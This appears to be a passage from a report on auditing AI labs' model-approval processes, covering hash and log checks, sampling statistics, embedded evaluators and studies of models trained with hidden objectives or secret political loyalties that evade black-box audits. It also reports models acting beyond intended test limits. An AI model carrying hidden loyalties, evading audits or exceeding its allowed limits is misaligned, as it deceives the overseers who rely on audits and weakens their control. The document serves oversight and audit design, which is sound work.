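The auditor starts with the approval form. It carries the hash of checkpoint 412 and both directors' digital signatures, which tie their approval to that file but don't prove that either director read anything. So she interviews the directors separately and asks each what they examined and whether they had doubts. She also compares dates. If the directors signed on 3 March and the evaluators finished their report on 5 March, the directors approved the model without the final results.

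The hash in the test report should match the one on the form, which would show that the directors relied on tests of the right file. The auditor then reruns a sample of the tests. Similar scores would show that the lab reported its results honestly, but not that it chose the right tests.

Next she needs a reference hash she can trust. She has the lab recompute it from the stored copy of checkpoint 412 while she watches, using a program she has inspected. A match proves that the stored file is the one the directors signed, but not that the servers are running it.

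The auditor uses the serving logs to list every model hash that the servers have loaded since January, then looks for an approval to match each one. If she started from the approval forms instead, she would find only approved models. Suppose the logs show nine hashes. One is checkpoint 412, which was approved, and six are converted copies that signed records trace back to it. Another is checkpoint 380, which researchers used without approval. Nobody can identify the last one, so it needs an investigation.

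The logs show only what the logged servers loaded. To look for missing servers, an auditor can compare the logs with the lab's inventory of chips. If the lab has assigned 10,000 chips to running models and the logs account for 9,700, the other 300 need an explanation. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and warn that it is technically hard to do well, so at the lower levels an auditor may have to take the lab's figures on trust.

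Finally, she takes a live sample. She chooses which servers to sample and when, gives no notice, and has an isolated machine recompute a random selection of answers using checkpoint 412. Suppose she checks 300 answers, finds nothing wrong, and can assume the test always detects a substitute. If 1% of all answers had come from another model, the chance of finding no such answers in a sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. She can therefore be fairly confident that the true share was below 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, she would need to check about 3,000 answers. The result applies only to the period she sampled.

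If everything matched except the two unexplained hashes, she could report that the lab followed its rule for checkpoint 412 and broke it for checkpoint 380. Her findings wouldn't show that checkpoint 412 was safe, since OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o might well have passed all of these checks too.

### What auditors find with different access

An auditor who also has to judge whether the directors should have approved the model needs to know what might be hidden in it. To test whether this can be discovered, researchers have planted a hidden objective in a model and asked others to find it.

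In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, four teams tried to identify the objective of such a model. Three succeeded, according to Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment*. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it questions. This suggests that greater access helps, but only one team was limited to questions, and its failure could partly reflect its skill or luck.

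The experiments in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* varied how much the auditor knew. The researchers trained open models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour a particular politician in certain conversations. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in no more than 2.5% of similar ones that weren't. Auditors could question the models but not look inside them, and they worked at five levels of knowledge:

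1. A model might have a hidden objective.
2. That objective might be a secret loyalty.
3. The auditor also knows the circumstances that trigger the loyalty.
4. The auditor knows whom the loyalty favours, but not the trigger.
5. The auditor knows both.

At the first three levels, five methods of questioning found nothing in 30 attempts each per model. At the fourth level, the best result was 17%. At the fifth, an automated auditor brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its attempts on the three main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of attempts before any loyalty training, so even a positive result was hard to interpret.

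Finding nothing in 30 attempts is compatible with a true detection rate of almost 10%, so a patient auditor might do somewhat better than these results suggest. The study also didn't test auditors who had access to the model's weights.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI model read 100 random training conversations and rated how worrying each one was. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the worst rating, and five of them were poisoned. When a thirty-second was poisoned, three got the worst rating, and one of them was poisoned. An auditor could reasonably investigate after a single hit. But if only one conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, she would have to sample about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including one, so the lab would do better to have a model scan the whole dataset. According to the study, a more sophisticated attacker might produce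 data that such a monitor wouldn't notice.

These results matter for choosing an assurance level because an AAL-1 auditor mostly questions the model, and that kind of access gave the worst results in both sets of experiments.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place outside evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, letting them watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. This access would be enough for most of the audit of Tern.

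On 29 September President Trump presented a voluntary accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, what they would see and whom they would report to.

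Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Amodei had said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October, according to two unnamed people. Anthropic's position seems to have softened within days. It told Reuters that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and doesn't seek to approve whole reports.

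At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, auditors depend on staff being willing to talk to them, and other employees may now be more cautious about doing so.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research group, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the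 internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, they can talk only to certain staff, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That omission is the most important one for joint approval. The closest thing to such a check is a follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI hope to carry out in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

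Apollo's publication terms would also limit an audit of approvals. Although OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If a director at Tern's lab admitted that she had signed without reading the report, an auditor under these terms might have no other evidence. If the lab then declined to confirm the admission, the auditor could say only that the lab had declined to confirm something.

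### Security, payment and expertise

Companies have real security reasons to limit outside access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that Google supported, lists seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the evaluator's work has ended. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted beyond the intended limits of tests by two outside partners. Some tests of this kind deliberately lower a model's safeguards to find out what it can do.

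An audit of approvals is much less dangerous because the auditor never has to take the weights away or run a model without its filters. She needs signatures, hashes and logs, and the lab's own machines can recompute the sampled answers. The records may still reveal unreleased models, so the lab could reasonably let her read them only on site and for a limited time.

Some security measures would interfere with the audit. Reuters reports that the labs and evaluators discussed having lab employees watch the embedded teams at work. An employee who sees which servers the auditor is about to sample could warn a colleague. A pilot with Google avoided a similar problem. Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which describes the work of AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads. Tern's lab could also let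 its auditor keep her sampling plan secret.

Payment is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but they accept that the hope of more work will still tempt auditors to please the client. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. A lab can easily afford that, but the fee could be a large part of a small auditor's income. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor that earned $5 million a year would get 20% of its income from a single $1 million audit.

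Accenture is so large that it would presumably pass this test easily. But Anthropic is paying for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. That seems right, because Accenture could lose more from a damaged partnership than from a cancelled audit. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, which would remove the fee but leave Anthropic in control of access. If the labs agreed to pay into a common fund that chose the auditor, no lab would choose its own auditor or pay it directly.

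Too few people can do this work, and many of the best qualified hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in the company from leading its audit, but would let them contribute as specialists if they disclose that stake. AI agents may eventually take over some of the testing. According to Techzine, Anthropic's auditing agents, working together, exposed up to 42% of hidden behaviours in certain cases, so people would still have to find most of them.

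Even experts have trouble judging what a model will do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results reveal much beyond the settings in which researchers ran the tests. The shortage of AI specialists affects an audit of approvals less, because auditors mostly compare records and interview people. Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary IT and security auditors have most of the skills needed to examine access controls and logs. Tern's lab could hire them now to check its signatures and hashes, and save the few AI specialists for judging whether the directors had good evidence when they signed.
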